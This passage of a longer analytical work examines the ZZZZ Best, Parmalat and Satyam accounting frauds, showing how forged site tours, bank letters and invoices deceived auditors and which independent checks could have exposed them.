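Minkow eventually agreed to a tour and sent two men to Sacramento to find a convincing building. By chance they chose the one Gray had already picked out. The match must have reassured Gray, since he had found the building without the company's help. But he and the forgers had both been looking for a large office building with work in progress, and Sacramento probably didn't have many of those.

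The two men told the construction supervisor that they were leasing agents with a large tenant to show round, and he gave them the keys for the weekend. They put up signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor. Prosecutors said Roddy bribed a guard to greet him and another ZZZZ Best official by name when they arrived with the accountants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Behind Sting Operations for ZZZZ Best Given 5-Year Sentence*. It isn't clear exactly how much notice the company had, but Gray had been looking for the site almost four weeks before the tour.

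### The letter he signed first

Before the tour, ZZZZ Best required Gray and the lawyer who went with him, Mark Moskowitz of Hughes Hubbard & Reed, to sign confidentiality letters. Gray promised to bring no one else from his firm and to tell no one, including his colleagues, where the building was. He also promised that after the tour he would not telephone the building's owner, any contractor or insurer, or anyone else involved in the project. The letter described Assured, which would conduct the tour, as "unaffiliated with Interstate Appraisal Services", but according to *Auditing Cases*, Minkow had set up both companies to generate false contracts.

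Gray's memo describes his visit. Morze flew up with the visitors, and Roddy met them at an office as the building manager. The two men said that a rooftop water tank that supplied the sprinklers had somehow emptied, damaging floors 17 and 18 and flooding the building down to about the fifth floor. The party looked briefly at floor 17, where a law firm had its offices, and then at floors 12 and 7. Morze pointed out the carpet, painting and cleaning that ZZZZ Best had supposedly done. When Gray noticed unfinished work, Morze said that it belonged to the tenants. The two men told Gray that the job had passed its final inspection and that ZZZZ Best would receive the last payment in early December.

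All of this would have looked much the same if ZZZZ Best had never been there, because the building was a new one that other contractors were finishing. For the job to be real, the building had to have flooded and ZZZZ Best had to have repaired it. The company had arranged any evidence of the flood or the repair that Gray saw on the tour.

| What persuaded the visitors | Where it came from | Who could have checked it |
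|---|---|---|
| The story of the flood | Morze and Roddy | The law firm on floor 17, the owner or the insurer |
| ZZZZ Best's signs | The forgers, who put them up for the visit | The construction supervisor |
| A guard who expected them | A bribe from Roddy | The guard's employer |
| Carpet and paintwork | The real contractors | The owner, or the city's building permits |

A lawyer on floor 17 would surely have remembered a flood, but Gray visited on a Sunday, when nobody was in the office to ask, and he had promised not to telephone people afterwards. The promise probably still allowed him to look up the building permit. When a congressman later asked whether he had, Gray said it "wouldn't be necessary to accomplish what I was setting out to accomplish". He gave the same answer about asking the owners whether they had made an insurance claim, because he had already seen the company's paperwork.

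Gray therefore used the paperwork to make sense of the building, though he had gone there for evidence that didn't depend on the paperwork. A visit provides such evidence only if the inspector can choose the site and the time, question people the company did not pick, and find something at the site that ties it to the particular job in the records. If the company allows a visit only on condition that he asks nobody else about it, he should treat the job as unverified.

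Sixteen days after the tour, ZZZZ Best began selling shares and warrants to the public, raising $13.2 million. According to *Auditing Cases*, the staged visits cost millions of dollars in all. That is far more than forging a contract costs, but the company could afford it as long as the auditors asked to see only a few sites and gave it time to prepare.

### A building too small for its carpet

In February 1987 Gray signed another confidentiality letter and visited a second supposed site, in San Diego. The Hustle's *The secretary who helped uncover one of America's strangest Ponzi schemes* says ZZZZ Best rented an old building there and filled it with cleaning equipment. The article places this before the share sale, but the contract is from December 1986, which fits Labaton's later date better.

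Labaton reproduces the contract. It charges $1,738,500 for removing 610,000 square feet of carpet padding at $2.85 a square foot, and $36,120 for cleaning another 172,000 square feet at 21 cents a square foot. It also converts the 610,000 square feet to 67,777 square yards. All three calculations are correct, so an auditor who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

The building had eight floors, and Gray testified that each was about 15,000 square feet:

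8 × 15,000 = 120,000 square feet

610,000 + 172,000 = 782,000 square feet

The contract therefore called for about six and a half times as much carpet as the building had floor space. Labaton adds that the largest office building in San Diego at the time had only about 525,000 square feet, so no office building in the city was big enough for the job. Gray could make this comparison without anyone's permission because he had the contract and had walked round the building.

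The contract's price, nearly $8.3 million, was also suspicious. Kurt Blackmon, who ran the Texas restoration firm that cleaned up the Las Vegas Hilton after its fire, said that contract had come to $2.1 million. When the Los Angeles Times asked him in July 1987 about a still larger ZZZZ Best contract, $13.8 million for two buildings in Dallas, he said that it would have been the biggest ever and that he had never heard of it. The auditors could have asked someone like Blackmon how large such jobs usually were, without revealing where any building was.

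### May to July 1987

The restoration jobs were the centre of the fraud, but the newspaper story that started its collapse was about credit card charges. In January 1986 a secretary named Robin Swanson bought $23.95 of flowers from a shop connected with Minkow and found a charge of $601.11 on her credit card. She spent months trying to get the money back and eventually sent her papers to Daniel Akst, a reporter at the Los Angeles Times.

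| Date in 1987 | Event | Did it concern the restoration jobs? |
|---|---|---|
| April | An informant approaches Ernst & Whinney, then withdraws his claim | Yes, he alleged that they were fictitious |
| 22 May | The Los Angeles Times reports false credit-card charges | No |
| 29 May | Auditors find cheques from Minkow to the informant | Indirectly |
| 2 June | Ernst & Whinney resigns | Yes, but the public did not yet know |
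| 2 July | Minkow resigns | Yes, though he publicly blamed his health |
| 3 July | The company announces doubts about its accounts | Yes |

Akst's article reported $72,000 of false charges to customers' cards in 1984 and 1985. The shares fell $4.25 that day. MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history* says that banks also withdrew their credit, which would have been especially dangerous for a company that needed new cash to pay itself for invented jobs. Minkow was about to buy KeyServ, a much larger carpet-cleaning business, for $25 million. Morze later claimed that the purchase would have let them stop inventing jobs and run an honest company, but a prosecutor called this a pipe dream.

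The auditors had more direct evidence by then. In April the informant had offered, for $25,000, to prove that one of Ernst & Whinney's clients was committing a massive fraud. The firm refused to pay, but it worked out that he meant ZZZZ Best. He then took back his story, and Congress later heard that Minkow had bribed him to do so. The Hustle describes a part-time accountant at Interstate raising concerns with the firm in about May, which may be the same approach. Minkow told the auditors that he did not know the informant. On 29 May they found cancelled cheques he had personally written to the man several months earlier. The cheques showed that Minkow had lied about knowing the informant, though they didn't prove that the jobs were false.

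Ernst & Whinney resigned four days later. It suspected that a major restoration contract did not exist, but it did not tell the SEC this until 16 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best Case Places SEC Procedures Under Scrutiny*. The rules then gave the company 15 days to report the resignation and the auditors another 30 to comment, and both took the full time. On 17 June the firm did forward an anonymous letter that accused ZZZZ Best of fraud. But earlier that month Gray had met the company's next auditor, Price Waterhouse, and according to his memo he expressed no reservations about management's integrity pending an inquiry by the board. In the meantime, people kept lending ZZZZ Best money that they never got back.

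In their inquiry, the independent directors and the company's lawyers examined both the credit-card charges and the restoration business. On 3 July the company said that the inquiry had raised "significant additional questions" about the restoration figures, and that Minkow had resigned the day before because of "severe medical problems". But a colleague, Charles Arrington, testified that on 1 July Minkow had given large problems with the restoration work as his reason for leaving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Minkow Disappeared After Firm Collapsed, Ex-Employee Testifies*. Morze said that he began phoning board members soon after the resignation to tell them that the restoration work was a hoax. ZZZZ Best filed for bankruptcy within days.

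The invented restoration business began in 1985 and lasted about two years, and the deception in Sacramento lasted just over seven months. At trial, Minkow's lawyer admitted that the jobs were false but said that gangsters had forced his client into the fraud. The jury convicted Minkow on 57 counts in December 1988.

### Whether the auditors had to find out

A House subcommittee questioned both auditors in January and February 1988 and published the hearings as *Failure of ZZZZ Best Co* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 1988). One defence of Greenspan, reasonable up to a point, is that an auditor's job is to check whether a company has accounted for its work properly, not whether it has done the work. Nobody expects an accountant to judge how well a carpet is laid, and Greenspan was right that auditors were not always required to visit sites. In 1998 the AICPA found no "prima facie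 evidence" that he had broken its code of conduct, and two state boards reached similar conclusions.

But a company may count revenue from a repair only if it has made the repair, so an auditor who approves the revenue needs grounds for believing that the work took place. Greenspan seems to have accepted this, since he told Congress that he had satisfied himself that the jobs existed. His mistake was to rely on evidence that Minkow's group could produce by itself.

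Ernst & Whinney had a better excuse before the share sale, because a review did not require site visits. In the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best's Accountants Cited for Laxity* (1988), one of the firm's directors said that it had gone "beyond what was required", and Gray said that what he saw had made sense at the time. The excuse is much weaker for San Diego, because by then the firm was working on an audit and Gray had seen that the building was small.

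The investors claimed that the firm had known of major problems in ZZZZ Best's accounts. In August 1994 the district court allowed part of their case to continue, without deciding whether the claim was true. According to Labaton, the investors were due to recover more than half of their losses by the time the lawsuits against the accountants, lawyers and bankers ended.

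## Writing to the bank: Parmalat's forged letter

People at the Italian dairy group Parmalat forged a letter on Bank of America paper saying that Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, had about €3.95 billion of cash and securities at the bank in New York. Bonlat had no account there. Grant Thornton, Bonlat's auditor, had the letter in its files for 2002, and so seemed to have better evidence than the accountants who toured ZZZZ Best's building.

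Most of Parmalat's business was real. It sold long-life milk and other food in about 30 countries and employed 36,000 people. After the collapse, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers cut the group's 2002 revenue figure from €7.6 billion to €6.2 billion, according to the annual report of Consob, Italy's stock-market regulator (*Relazione per l'anno 2003*, 2004). About four-fifths of the reported sales were therefore genuine. The larger falsehoods were about the group's assets and debts.

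### Why Parmalat needed false assets

Calisto Tanzi, who founded Parmalat in 1961, borrowed heavily to buy food businesses around the world. Many of them earned little, and the South American ones lost money. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005), a law-review article that draws on the managers' testimony, reports that Tanzi also confessed to diverting €638 million to his family's travel business. Parmalat needed new loans to pay the interest on its old ones, and lenders would have refused if the accounts had shown the losses.

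The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* alleged in July 2004 that Parmalat "sold" uncollectible debts at full value to shell companies it owned. If a customer owed €100 million and would never pay, Parmalat should have written off the debt and reported a loss. Its books would instead show €100 million due from a shell company, and no loss.

But a group also has to publish consolidated accounts, which treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one business and cancel any debts between them. Cancelling the shell's debt to Parmalat would expose the loss again unless the shell had an asset from outside the group.

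| | Parmalat's books | Shell company's books | Group accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the "sale" | €100m due from the shell | €100m owed to Parmalat, and a worthless debt | No asset, so the loss shows |
| After inventing a bank deposit | €100m due from the shell | €100m owed to Parmalat, and €100m in the bank | €100m in the bank, so the loss is hidden |

The false cash also helped Parmalat to borrow, but investors asked why a company with so much cash kept borrowing. Between the end of 1997 and September 2003, reported debt rose from €2.5 billion to €6 billion, and reported cash and similar assets rose from €1.5 billion to €3.7 billion. In 2001 Parmalat told investors that most of the money was in "high quality investments in solid European jurisdictions", whereas the forged Bank of America letter later placed it in New York.

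### Bonlat and the Cuban milk

Bonlat was the most important shell company. The SEC dates its creation to 1998 and Storelli to 1999. Bonlat took over about €1.5 billion of non-existent assets from older shells, and by September 2003 its books listed €8.6 billion of assets that nobody could substantiate. The SEC said Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's finance chief until March 2003, had admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented.

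Parmalat changed its main auditor at about the same time, with Deloitte & Touche replacing Grant Thornton in 1999. Italian law required companies to change auditors periodically so that the new one would have no attachment to earlier work. But Grant Thornton went on auditing Bonlat and other offshore subsidiaries, where, according to Consob, most of the falsification seems to have taken place.

Luciano Del Soldato, a later finance chief, told investigators that two Grant Thornton partners had advised Parmalat to set up Bonlat. The Los Angeles Times' *Judges Question Parmalat's Finance Directors, Auditor* reported that Italian authorities had detained Lorenzo Penca and Maurizio Bianchi on that suspicion. Before his arrest, Penca had said the firm was a victim of the fraud, according to the Taipei Times (2003). The firm denied helping to hide Parmalat's true finances.

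Storelli describes forgery as routine at Parmalat. At the end of each quarter, Tonna and an internal accountant estimated how large a shortfall Bonlat had to cover. Del Soldato worked out what results the group wanted to report, and staff then produced documents to match.

One of the resulting transactions was a sale of 300,000 tons of milk powder to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Supposedly, a Singaporean company called Camfield had sold the powder to Bonlat, which had shipped it to Cuba. On paper, Camfield's chief executive was the switchboard operator at Parmalat's head office, who knew nothing about it.

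Cuba had about 11 million people:

300,000,000 kg ÷ 11,000,000 people = about 27 kg of powder each

Tonna later remarked that every Cuban could have swum in 60 gallons of milk. An auditor could have calculated this from the office, as with ZZZZ Best's carpet in San Diego. The shipment would also have filled more than 10,000 containers, so a real sale would have left records with shipping lines, ports and the Cuban importer.

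### The letter of 6 March 2003

False sales explained where Bonlat's supposed money had come from, but Bonlat also needed a bank account to hold it. Tonna testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random. Bonlat told Grant Thornton that it had three accounts there and authorised the auditors to check them, according to American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal*. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request to the bank's New York office. A reply dated 6 March 2003 arrived about three months later.

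The reply listed an ordinary deposit of $336 million and two securities deposits of $849 million and $3.54 billion. It carried the signature of Agnes Belgrave, who worked in that office but said she had never signed it. The bank said that it had never received the request and that the accounts had never existed.

According to Tonna, the forgers needed only a scanner, a computer and a printer. Just Food's *Parmalat reported to be heading for bankruptcy* cited an Italian newspaper's report that someone had scanned the bank's logo. The SEC alleged that Parmalat had also forged statements for the account, so a match between the statements and the letter would not have shown that either was genuine.

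Parmalat later said that the letter certified about €3.95 billion at the end of 2002. But according to the SEC, the whole group reported only €3.36 billion of cash and marketable securities for the same date. One subsidiary, Bonlat, therefore seemed to hold more than the entire group. Parmalat may have classified some of Bonlat's holdings under another heading, but an auditor should have asked about the discrepancy.

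More than nine-tenths of the money was supposedly in securities. A real holding would consist of particular bonds or shares, each with an issuer and usually some income, so the auditors could also have asked for a list and looked for the interest payments.

### Who posted the request

American Banker could not establish whether Grant Thornton mailed the request itself or let Bonlat do it. The bank's statement that nothing arrived is consistent with both. Bonlat's managers, if they were given the letter to mail, could have kept it and written the reply themselves. If Grant Thornton mailed it, someone must have intercepted it or given the firm a false address, as at Equity Funding.

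In a third claim, investors who sued alleged that Grant Thornton had failed at least eight times to send confirmation requests in its audits of Parmalat's subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*. The allegation doesn't show what happened to this particular request.

The route of the reply matters as much as the route of the request, and current rules on confirmations cover both. A forger who had kept the request would still have needed to get a reply to the auditors. In 2003 Grant Thornton could have phoned the New York office, using a number it had looked up itself, and asked whether Belgrave had written the letter.

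Writing to a real bank doesn't guarantee an independent answer either. Luca Sala, who had arranged financing for Parmalat at Bank of America's Milan office, later confessed to receiving more than €20 million in commissions from the company, according to Time's *How It All Went So Sour*. The bank said it had not known at the time. Time does not connect Sala with the forged letter, but an auditor would still do better to write to the department that keeps the accounts than to the banker who looks after the client.

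### Bonds that Parmalat had not bought back

During 2003 Parmalat told investors that it had used spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its own debt. It had not, and investors still held the bonds. This was useful to the forgers because it reduced the false cash and the reported debt together. A simplified example shows the effect:

| | Reported cash | Reported bond debt | Bonds that investors hold |
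|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invented purchase | €6bn | €8bn | €8bn |
| After "buying back" €3bn | €3bn | €5bn | €8bn |

The change leaves the company with €3 billion less false cash for an auditor to ask about. It looks harmless because reported debt minus reported cash is €2 billion in both rows.

Even if Bonlat's account had been genuine and Bank of America had confirmed every euro in it, Parmalat's books would still have left out €2.9 billion of bonds. Finding those bonds would have required a completeness test, as would finding computing jobs that an AI lab had left out of its logs.

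Outside records of Parmalat's bonds were fairly easy to find. *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese, i mercati finanziari* (Senato della Repubblica, 2004), the report of an Italian parliamentary inquiry, counted 32 Parmalat bond issues since 1997, worth about €7 billion. In September 2003 the group reported only about €4 billion of bond debt. Some bonds might have matured by then, but anyone who added up the issues would have wanted proof of what had happened to the other €3 billion or so. PricewaterhouseCoopers later put the group's true bond debt at €7.7 billion.

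The auditors should have obtained the proof from the paying agents, the banks that pass interest from a company to its bondholders. The agent for each issue would have known how many bonds were still earning interest. Parmalat might have answered that Bonlat had bought the bonds and kept them, but then a custodian bank would have been holding them for Bonlat, and the auditors could have asked that bank. The auditors would also have needed a list of issues from stock exchanges or the banks that sold the bonds, because Parmalat could have left an issue off its own list.

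The SEC alleged that Parmalat had hidden debt in several ways, the largest of which was the false purchases. According to the amended complaint, they removed about €3.3 billion of debt, somewhat more than the €2.9 billion that Parmalat had announced to investors.

| Alleged method | Amount | Who should have had a record |
|---|---|---|
| Recording bonds as bought back | €3.3bn | Paying agents and bondholders |
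| Recording loans as shareholders' money | €1.0bn | The lenders |
| Selling customers' debts while secretly guaranteeing them | €0.5bn | The buyers of those debts |
| Leaving out a promise to buy an investment back | €0.4bn | The investors |
| Dropping a Brazilian subsidiary's debt when selling it | €0.3bn | The subsidiary's lenders |
| Describing bank loans as loans within the group | €0.3bn | The banks |
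| Recording unpaid bills as paid | €0.2bn | The suppliers |

These items add up to €6.0 billion of the €7.9 billion that the SEC said was missing. Every debt had a creditor who expected payment, which made the debts hard to hide forever. But most creditors knew only about their own loans and had no reason to add up all of Parmalat's debts.

### July to December 2003

Consob began asking serious questions in July 2003. A planned bond issue had upset investors in February, and another Italian food group, Cirio, had recently defaulted on its bonds. When Parmalat's shares fell earlier, the company had complained to Consob that speculators were manipulating the price. Consob investigated and found no manipulation.

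From July to October, Consob sent eleven formal requests for information to Parmalat's directors, its internal board of auditors and its outside audit firms. The auditors' answers revealed how much of the group's cash was supposedly in Bonlat and drew attention to about €500 million that Bonlat had put into Epicurum, a Cayman Islands fund.

Epicurum was less than a year old and had not published any accounts. Tonna and Del Soldato testified that it had no real activities and that Bonlat had "paid" for its share with money that the Tanzi family's travel business owed and would not repay. Deloitte would not approve the half-year accounts without better information about the fund. Storelli dates this refusal to 31 October, while the SEC dates it to 11 November.

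Parmalat then promised to turn its investment in Epicurum into cash by 4 December. This was a much harder test than an auditor's letter, because the company had to produce real money. It missed the deadline, and a few days later it failed to repay a €150 million bond on time, although the bond was less than 4% of the €4.2 billion of cash and liquid assets that Parmalat claimed to have. It repaid the bond four days late, with help from its banks.

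On 9 December Tanzi and his son Stefano met a New York investment firm to discuss selling the company. When they mentioned a cash shortage, someone from the firm pointed to the large balance in the accounts. Stefano Tanzi replied that the money was not there, according to the SEC's *Complaint* of 29 December. Del Soldato added that the true debt was €10 billion and that Parmalat had never bought back the €2.9 billion of bonds. The next day the firm told the Tanzis that they had to make this public, and broke off talks when they would not.

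Tanzi resigned in mid-December, and Enrico Bondi, a specialist in rescuing companies, took over. Under pressure from Consob, Grant Thornton wrote to Bank of America again. This time the bank received the letter and answered that it had no account for Bonlat and that the document of 6 March was false. Parmalat announced this on 19 December in a statement quoted in DairyReporter's *More revelations plunge Parmalat deeper into crisis* (2003). The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 24 December.

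According to Rossi (2004), Consob's president, Lamberto Cardia, told parliament that the regulator had intervened 75 times and could not have done more. Consob's persistence helped to end the fraud, but the regulator knew about Bonlat's supposed cash by the end of October, and nearly seven weeks passed before anyone got an answer from the bank. Most of its requests went to Parmalat's directors and auditors, who either had reason to lie or were relying on forged papers. Consob had an information-sharing agreement with the SEC and eventually used it to ask about the account.

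### The date of the denial and the age of the fraud

Accounts of the collapse disagree about when the bank gave its answer. Storelli, relying on an Italian newspaper, describes a three-line fax of 9 December, and The CFO's *Parmalat* puts the warning in November. But the Taipei Times reported Parmalat's own statement that the bank had answered Grant Thornton on Wednesday of that week, 17 December.

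The regulators' documents support the later date. Consob's report says the missing money came to light on 18 December. The SEC's amended complaint puts the bank's denial after the meeting of 9 December and after press reports about the account. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that Grant Thornton said it told Consob immediately. If the bank had answered on 9 December, there would be a delay of more than a week to explain.

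The forged letter therefore survived for just over nine months, from the date on it to the bank's denial. The SEC dates the wider fraud from at least 1997, a survival time of six years or more, and alleges that Parmalat was using shell companies to hide losses as early as 1995. Del Soldato said the falsification began in the 1980s. A single letter did not have to last long, because the forgers could make new documents for each audit.

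### What the courts decided

Parmalat settled the SEC's case in July 2004 without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2004). In June 2005 a judge in Milan sentenced Tonna to two and a half years in prison and gave several other participants shorter terms. A court later sentenced Tanzi to ten years.

The lawsuits against the auditors and banks established much less about who was to blame. Bondi sued many of them, claiming that they had helped to hide Parmalat's condition. They denied it, and Bank of America countersued Parmalat for more than $1 billion. Judge Lewis Kaplan, of the federal court in New York, let that claim proceed, according to JURIST's *Judge allows Bank of America to pursue counterclaim against Parmalat* (2006). In July 2009 the bank agreed to pay Parmalat $100 million to end one of the cases. Merrill Lynch, ING and Banca Monte Parma had settled for a combined €72 million,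 the magazine CFO reported.

Kaplan then dismissed three other lawsuits against Bank of America and Grant Thornton, according to Courthouse News' *Parmalat Suits Against BofA, Auditor Dismissed*. He reasoned that Parmalat could not recover money for a fraud its own executives had committed. They had raised money that the company spent on its business, even if some of them also meant to steal part of it. The ruling could be appealed, and it did not depend on whether Grant Thornton had handled the bank letter properly.

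## When two sources disagree: Satyam's false bank balances

Grant Thornton had a single forged letter about Parmalat's account. Price Waterhouse, Satyam's auditor, sometimes had two letters about deposits at the same bank. One came straight from the bank and gave a small balance or none, while the other came through Satyam and gave a balance of billions of rupees. The auditors decided that the letters covered different deposits, and they approved the accounts.

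Most of the detail comes from *In the Matter of Price Waterhouse and Ors*, an order that SEBI, India's securities regulator, issued against the auditors in January 2018. The auditors did not dispute that the bank papers were false, but they denied knowing it. A tribunal later quashed the order's main penalty.

### Invoices that skipped five systems

Satyam billed customers largely for its engineers' time, and it used six linked computer systems to produce a genuine invoice. The first gave the project a number. Others listed the projects, assigned staff and recorded their hours, and a billing system turned the hours into a partial bill. The sixth, the Invoice Management System, produced the invoice, which staff then transferred to the general ledger.

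For urgent bills, someone with an administrator's login could also load a spreadsheet straight into the invoice system. The auditors said that Satyam had produced 74,625 invoices this way. SEBI concluded that 7,561 of them, about one in ten, were false. A Satyam finance executive who was shown false and genuine invoices under cross-examination could not tell them apart.

But the false invoices had no project, recorded hours or partial bill behind them. The finance staff who chased customers for payment couldn't see these invoices, so nobody called a customer about a bill it had never received. An auditor could have picked invoices from the ledger and checked whether engineers had recorded hours for them. Satyam also ran the timesheet system, but many employees who presumably knew nothing of the fraud entered data in it.

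| Year to March | False invoices in the ledger | Value (₹bn) | Recorded as paid (₹bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 267 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| 2005 | 451 | 3.09 | 3.05 |
| 2006 | 1,180 | 6.33 | 6.08 |
| 2007 | 654 | 6.79 | 6.10 |
| 2008 | 2,483 | 17.34 | 15.90 |
| April to September 2008 | 1,568 | 11.78 | 6.55 |
| Total | 6,603 | 47.47 | 39.83 |

The total of 6,603 is lower than 7,561 because some of the false invoices never reached the ledger. It is also consistent with the SEC (2011) complaint, which alleged that Satyam's managers created more than 6,000 false invoices for use in the ledger.

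Satyam's internal auditors noticed that the invoice system and the ledger disagreed. In their reports on three customers for early 2007, they called for the two to be reconciled, but they marked the matter as settled. Price Waterhouse said it had not known of these reports.

In December 2005 a Satyam employee emailed the auditors an administrator's login and password for a copy of the billing database. SEBI thought the auditors could have used the login to trace invoices back to the work they billed for. Price Waterhouse answered that the database was only a test copy and that Satyam could restrict what the login showed. Nobody could establish whether the auditors had ever used the login, because most of the access logs had been destroyed before the investigation began.

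Another 27 invoices, totaling $58.16 million, billed seven customers that did not exist, including AutoTech Service and Cellnet. Finance staff could see these invoices, which had supporting papers, but had no reason to chase payment because the books showed that each was paid on its due date. The invoices were for software products, which Satyam hardly sold. The auditors selected every new customer that year for checking, according to their working papers. Searching a public register for the seven companies would have been a better test than reading their invoices.

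### The New York account

If an invoice is recorded as paid, the bank account should show a matching payment. Satyam's main current account was at the New York branch of India's Bank of Baroda and supposedly held about three-quarters of the money in the company's current accounts.

| Date | Balance in the books (₹bn) | Balance according to the bank (₹bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2007 | 5.43 | 0.49 |
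| 30 September 2007 | 4.15 | 0.29 |
| 31 December 2007 | 5.96 | 0.25 |
| 31 March 2008 | 8.55 | 0.44 |
| 30 June 2008 | 12.76 | 0.22 |
| 30 September 2008 | 17.83 | 0.51 |

SEBI's investigators said Satyam's accounts department received two versions of the account's statements. Accurate daily statements arrived by email. A monthly version with extra receipts came by internal courier from the chairman's office, and staff used it to close the books. The auditors said they had never heard of the daily statements, and SEBI accepted that the evidence did not prove otherwise.

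The auditors' main test was to compare the ledger with Satyam's bank reconciliation and the monthly statement. All three came from Satyam, so they agreed.

Price Waterhouse audited Satyam for 34 quarters. Its papers contained confirmations from the New York branch for only 12 of them, and all 12 had come through Satyam. SEBI described them as photocopies of emails. The bank told SEBI in October 2009 that it had never received a confirmation request from Price Waterhouse, and the firm could not produce a copy of one. Yet the firm had written directly to other banks where Satyam had little or no money.

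One of the audit managers remembered it differently. He testified that the team first sent requests in the usual Indian format, got no response from the branch, and then switched to an American form. He also said that a Satyam employee in New Jersey dealt with the branch. Records from Srinivas Talluri, one of the two partners who signed the audits, suggest that this employee asked the branch for confirmations, had them faxed to a number she supplied, and forwarded them to colleagues in India.

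Talluri also submitted a handwriting expert's report to support his claim that the disputed confirmations matched ones SEBI had obtained from the branch. SEBI replied that the important question was how the auditors had obtained the disputed confirmations, not whether they were forged. SEBI's reply is a fair criticism of the audit, but it leaves some doubt about where the false figures entered the papers.

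The auditors also asked customers to confirm their debts, writing to 22 in September 2006, 15 in March 2007 and 16 in September 2007, and received one reply in total. The March letters asked customers to answer only if they disagreed, so silence counted as agreement, even for a debt of $7.7 million. After September 2007 the auditors stopped asking for confirmations, citing the poor response. Instead, they looked for the customers' payments in Satyam's bank statements, where the forgers had already entered them.

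### Two letters from one bank

Satyam's books showed a further ₹33 billion at five banks in fixed deposits, which earn interest for an agreed period. This was 62.5% of its reported cash. The table gives the position on 30 September 2008, except in the last column, which covers the six quarters up to that date.

| Bank | In the books (₹m) | Confirmed to SEBI by the bank (₹m) | Quarters in which the auditors got a direct reply |
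|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | 6,133.2 | 13.2 | 1 of 6 |
| HDFC Bank | 7,041.6 | nil | 1 of 6 |
| HSBC | 7,989.5 | nil | 5 of 6 |
| ICICI Bank | 7,253.0 | nil | 1 of 6 |
| BNP Paribas | 4,766.4 | 86.4 | 5 of 6 |
| Total | 33,183.7 | 99.6 | 13 of 30 |

Price Waterhouse told SEBI in 2009 that each quarter one of its managers signed a request letter to each bank, and Satyam sent it on with a covering note. This gave Satyam control of the outgoing post, but 13 genuine replies still reached the auditors' office. SEBI's investigators found that the deposit balances in these replies were complete and correct. It isn't clear why Satyam let those requests through.

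A second set of letters, addressed to the auditors, arrived through Satyam. All five banks later said that they had not sent them.

SEBI accused the auditors of ignoring the banks' replies and relying only on the letters that supported the books. The auditors said that they had used both, and gave BNP Paribas as an example. For 30 September 2008 the bank's own letter showed ₹86.4 million, and the letter from Satyam showed ₹4,680 million:

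86.4 + 4,680 = 4,766.4 million rupees

The amounts in the two letters add up to exactly the balance in the books. The auditors had assumed that the direct reply covered current accounts and short-term deposits, and that another branch had written separately about the long-term ones. Whoever forged the second letter had apparently subtracted the genuine balance from the total in the books, so that an auditor could add the two amounts together without noticing a conflict.

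This example supports the auditors' claim that they did not simply throw the true letters away. But SEBI found no case in which two branches of the same bank had each written to the auditors directly, so the auditors had little basis for their assumption. The assumption was even harder to defend for HSBC, where the books showed almost ₹8 billion and the true balance was zero.

The auditors should have given almost no weight to the letter's match with the books, since a forger at Satyam would have made them match. But the bank's lower figure was what they should have expected if the money was missing. If the money was real, that figure made sense only if the bank had left out some deposits. The auditors could have settled this by asking the bank for one total covering all of Satyam's accounts at every branch.

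The letters from Satyam had other oddities. The books listed more than 20 deposits at each bank, but each letter gave only a single total, without the account details the auditors had requested. The letters carried the address of the bank's head office instead of the relevant branch, and one in ICICI's name did not even mention Satyam by name. SEBI accepted that banks had no standard format for replies, so an unusual layout alone proved little.

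One member of the audit team testified that the auditors had asked Satyam why more banks had not replied directly, but that "this was not pursued". Instead, they used the deposit receipts as their main evidence, but these were apparently forged as well. Auditing rules already gave more weight to evidence that auditors obtained directly than to evidence that came through the company, and Price Waterhouse's own manual warned that clients might withhold or alter replies.

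The interest on the deposits offered another possible check, because banks deducted tax from it and Satyam could claim that tax back. SEBI accused the auditors of missing differences between Satyam's books and its tax return. It dropped the charge because such figures can differ for ordinary reasons and SEBI had not shown a link to the fraud.

### What the auditors knew

Price Waterhouse argued that Satyam's senior managers had deceived the auditors with convincing forgeries, and that an auditor is not a detective. It said cash had seemed a fairly low risk because large cash balances were normal at Satyam's competitors. It also said that Indian banks often failed to answer auditors, and that professional guidance recommended inspecting deposit receipts.

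SEBI did not think this excused the auditors, since cash and deposits made up about 70% of Satyam's assets. It decided that lapses on this scale over eight years could not be mere negligence, and inferred that the auditors were complicit. It barred firms in the Price Waterhouse network for two years, and the two partners for three, from certifying the accounts of listed Indian companies. It also ordered the partners and the Bangalore firm to give up ₹130.9 million in fees, plus interest.

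The auditors' 2011 settlements with American regulators suggest a less sinister explanation. The SEC (2011) found that staff at the Indian firms "routinely relinquished control" of cash confirmations to their clients, and it imposed a $6 million penalty. The PCAOB (2011) added $1.5 million and found that the auditors had departed from their own plan by letting Satyam's managers send the requests and return the replies. The firms neither admitted nor denied the PCAOB's findings. If the auditors treated other clients the same way, their handling of Satyam's confirmations is weak evidence of a secret arrangement.

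On 9 September 2019 India's Securities Appellate Tribunal quashed the two-year ban. It found no "shred of evidence" that the auditors had fabricated anything or colluded with Satyam's management, according to Outlook Business' *SAT Gives Major Relief To PwC In Satyam Computers' Audit Case* (2019). The Hindu reported that the tribunal considered the ban punitive, although SEBI could take only remedial or preventive measures. The tribunal also held that only the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India could discipline its members, according to Rediff's *Tribunal sets aside Sebi ban on PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2019).

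The auditors did not win on every point. SCC Online reported that the tribunal upheld the order to give up the fees with interest, though Rediff described that part as only partly allowed. In 2012, the Institute had already struck off one of the partners, S. Gopalakrishnan, for professional misconduct. Both partners were also defendants in a criminal trial in India with Satyam's chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju.

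### The last attempt to replace the cash

Raju's confession puts the false cash at ₹50.4 billion out of ₹53.6 billion, or 94%. With the other items he listed, the hole in the balance sheet on 30 September 2008 was:

| Item | ₹bn |
|---|---|
| Cash that did not exist | 50.4 |
| Interest that no bank owed | 3.8 |
| Customer debts that did not exist | 4.9 |
| Borrowing left out of the books | 12.3 |
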